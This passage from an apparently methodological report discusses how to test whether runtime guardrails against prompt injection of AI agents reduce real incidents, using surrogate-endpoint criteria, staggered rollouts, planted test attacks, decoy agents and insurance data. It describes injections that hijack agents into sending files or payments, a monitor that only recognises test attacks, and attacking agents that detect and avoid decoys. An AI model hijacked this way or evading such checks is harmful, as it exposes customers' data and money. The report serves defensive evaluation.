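Here A is the number of attacks that would have succeeded without the control, and L is the average loss from each. A share m of those attackers try another method, which works with probability s and costs the victim L′ when it does. Suppose a guardrail stops 100 attacks that would have cost $10,000 each. If 40% of the attackers switch to a method that works half the time and does the same damage, the guardrail reduces losses by $800,000 instead of $1 million. If the new method costs victims $50,000 each time it works, the guardrail doesn't reduce total losses.

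A guardrail can also benefit companies that don't use it. If it becomes so common that a type of attack is no longer profitable, criminals may abandon that attack altogether. A comparison of companies with and without the guardrail would then understate its effect.

### When a proxy can stand in for harm

Medical researchers often can't wait years to see whether a treatment prevents death or disability, so they measure something earlier, called a surrogate endpoint. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out when this is valid. *Informed decision‐making* explains that a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome.

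The key condition can be written for runtime protection as follows, where Z is whether a company has the control, S is its score on the proxy, and T is whether it has an incident:

**P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)**

The control must affect harm only through the proxy, so once we know a company's score, knowing whether it has the control doesn't help us predict its risk any better. The proxy must also predict incidents, and the change that the control makes in the proxy must change the incident rate.

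Researchers often turn this into four checks. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* applies them to natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, with relapses in the first year as the surrogate and worsening disability at two years as the outcome. The drug must improve the outcome, it must improve the surrogate, the surrogate and the outcome must be correlated, and the drug's effect on the outcome must no longer be statistically significant after adjusting for the surrogate.

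Correlation is only one of the four. In this invented example, companies test themselves with planted attacks and score either good or poor. A monitor raises the share of companies with a good score from 30% to 80%.

| | Share with a good score | Yearly incidents, good score | Yearly incidents, poor score | Yearly incidents, all companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 30% | 2% | 10% | 7.6% |
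| Monitor that stops real attacks | 80% | 2% | 10% | 3.6% |
| Monitor that only recognises the test attacks | 80% | 7% | 10% | 7.6% |

In every row, companies with good scores have fewer incidents. The last monitor improves scores as much as the second one but prevents no incidents, because it moves companies into the group with good scores while their risk stays at 10%. It fails Prentice's condition because companies with good scores have a 2% risk without the monitor and a 7% risk with it.

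A proxy can also miss a real benefit. If a company removes an agent's permission to send files, incidents may fall sharply while the input filter's block rate stays the same. A proxy that works for comparing two filters may therefore be useless for comparing a filter with a permission limit. A proxy that tracked incidents under last year's attacks would also need to be checked again against current ones.

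*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the criteria's main requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* considers the criteria important as concepts but of limited use in practice. For AI incidents, however, the fourth check is too easy to pass. When incidents are rare, almost any effect will lack statistical significance, so a bad proxy could pass in a small study.

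Checking whether a security metric tracks incidents is even harder when protection is very good. *Assessing correlates of protection in vaccine trials* adapts the criteria to highly effective vaccines. If hardly any vaccinated people fall ill, researchers have few cases for testing whether those with a stronger immune response were better protected. A guardrail that prevented nearly all incidents would likewise leave few incidents to compare with its metrics.

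A proxy is more likely to track incidents if it measures something close to the harm. For example, the share of test attacks that end in a payment to the wrong account depends on the filter, the model, the permissions and the approval step, while a filter's block rate reflects only the filter. But even the payment rate can't show whether real attackers have switched to another method.

### Switching protection on by lottery

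A company that supplies a guardrail to thousands of customers could randomly choose which of them get a new version first. This would remove the confounding that affected the studies in conventional IT.

A study can also stagger the rollout so that every customer eventually gets the guardrail. Suppose 6,000 customers are split into three equal groups, 0.5% of unprotected customers have an incident each quarter, and the guardrail halves that rate. No group has the guardrail in the first quarter, and one more group gets it at the start of each following quarter.

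| Quarter | Protected customers | Their incidents | Unprotected customers | Their incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 6,000 | 30 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 5 | 4,000 | 20 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 10 | 2,000 | 10 |
| 4 | 6,000 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

Only the second and third quarters allow a comparison under the same conditions. A before-and-after comparison of the first and fourth quarters would give the wrong result if attacks became more common during the year. With 45 incidents in the two useful quarters, the study would have only a slightly better than even chance of detecting the halving, so it needs more customers or more quarters.

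This design could settle whether a particular guardrail reduces incidents among its customers. Sangfor's frequent updates would suit the design well, since each could go to a random half of customers a few weeks before the rest.

The main source of bias is uneven detection. As in the Israeli survey, protected customers can look worse because better monitoring finds more of their incidents, so investigators should search the same records in both groups without knowing which customers had the guardrail. Displacement is another problem, because attackers who fail against protected customers may try unprotected ones.

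Making some customers wait for a new version seems ethically acceptable when nobody knows whether it is better and they keep the old one in the meantime. Withholding a fix for an attack that criminals are already using would be much harder to justify. The supplier should get customers' consent and agree beforehand on a result that would end the trial early.

### Harmless attacks in live traffic

Planted attacks can check a filter's block rate. They can also test the company's whole response if testers send them at random times that the analysts don't know. A safe planted attack might tell the agent to send a meaningless code to an address the testers control.

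Testers who plant attacks know when each one began and which ones nobody found, so their data on detection latency doesn't have the gaps found in data from live incidents. If several hundred companies planted the same attacks and also recorded their incidents, researchers could check whether the test scores meet Prentice's condition. A company that runs the tests alone learns how well its controls handle the planted attacks, but not whether that reduces harm.

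The main bias is that planted attacks may be easier to catch than real ones, especially once the guardrail has been trained on them. A supplier that trains on each month's test attacks could unintentionally produce the last row of the example above. Someone other than the supplier should write the attacks and change them often.

The agent handles real data during tests, so testers must never plant an instruction to hand over a customer's file or make a real payment, even if they promise to reverse it later. They should also keep the attacks inside systems whose owners have agreed to the tests, because an injection posted on a public page could reach other companies' agents. Staff should know that tests take place, but not when, and the company should suspend testing during a real attack.

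### Decoys that record real attempts

Decoy agents could help explain OWASP's low count, and they can also test a guardrail against real attackers. Researchers could put the guardrail on a random half of a few hundred decoys and expose all of them to the same channels. They would learn how many hijacking attempts arrive and what share succeed with and without the guardrail.

The decoys need a reliable sign that an attack has worked. Fake tools like AgentShield's could provide one, and *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) treats any call to such a tool as a confirmed injection. That is a little too strong, because a model can also call a fake tool by mistake. Researchers should check the agent's context before counting the call as a successful attack.

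Attackers may avoid the decoys. In research on AI agents that break into servers, *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an attacking agent that correctly identified open-source decoys 97% of the time when its instructions listed the telltale signs, and 19% of the time when they didn't. Suppose 900 ordinary attackers and 100 skilled ones come across a decoy, and 19% of the ordinary attackers and 97% of the skilled ones recognise and avoid it. The decoy would record 729 ordinary attackers and three skilled ones, so the skilled share would fall from 10% of all attackers to 0.4% of those recorded. A guardrail could therefore do very well in a study based on decoys and still fail against skilled attackers, who are the most likely to cause a large loss.

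Decoys also can't measure losses, since they contain nothing worth stealing.

The main danger of decoys is to other people. An attacker who hijacks a decoy might use it to send spam or attack someone else, so researchers have to block or fake its outgoing connections. The decoy may also collect personal data from innocent visitors or from files stolen elsewhere. *InferD* (2026), a decoy framework for servers that run AI models, cites work on the privacy and legal implications of such data. Some decoys also counterattack. *Say Shibboleth* describes one, Mantis, that can lead an attacking agent to compromise the attacker's own machine. A study of attack rates doesn't need to counterattack, and the machine might belong to another victim.

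### Guardrail settings and insurance claims

Insurers could record which guardrails each client runs, how they are configured and how much of the client's AI use they cover, then compare later claims. This is the only one of the four designs that measures money lost through any route, including routes attackers have switched to. It could show whether companies with stricter permissions or better filters have fewer and smaller losses, and whether any runtime metric predicts those losses after adjusting for company size and AI use.

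The settings should come from the guardrail's dated records. Resilience's figures on controls come from its clients' own reports, and its technical adviser notes that every client understands it needs multi-factor login, but few can say what share of privileged accounts have it. Dated settings also keep hindsight from affecting the data, because the insurer has them before anyone knows which clients will file claims.

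Clients choose their own guardrails, so confounding remains the main bias. Insurers could reduce it by offering a free guardrail to randomly selected clients and comparing incidents among all clients who got the offer, including those who declined it, with incidents among clients who didn't.

Insurance claims need more consistent labels before a study can use them to count AI incidents. *What the Gemini and Claude hacking incidents mean for cyber insurers* (Recamara, 2026) reports that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents sits in policies that nobody designed for autonomous systems. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reports that it is unsettled whether an autonomous AI system fits the usual definition of a cyber attacker. If insurers answer this differently, one will pay a claim that another would reject for the same event.

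The study would also have to be very large. At Resilience's rates, about 3 in 100 policies have a claim with a loss each year. If one in 20 of those losses came through an AI agent, the study would need about 30,000 policies with runtime protection and 30,000 without to detect a halving of the losses that came through agents. Several insurers would have to pool their data to reach that number.

Clients have good reason to worry that an insurer could use the information to raise premiums for companies that admit to weak settings, or to refuse a claim because someone had turned off a filter the week before. A separate research body could hold the data and give insurers only grouped results. Without a safeguard like this, the companies with the worst protection would be the least likely to take part.
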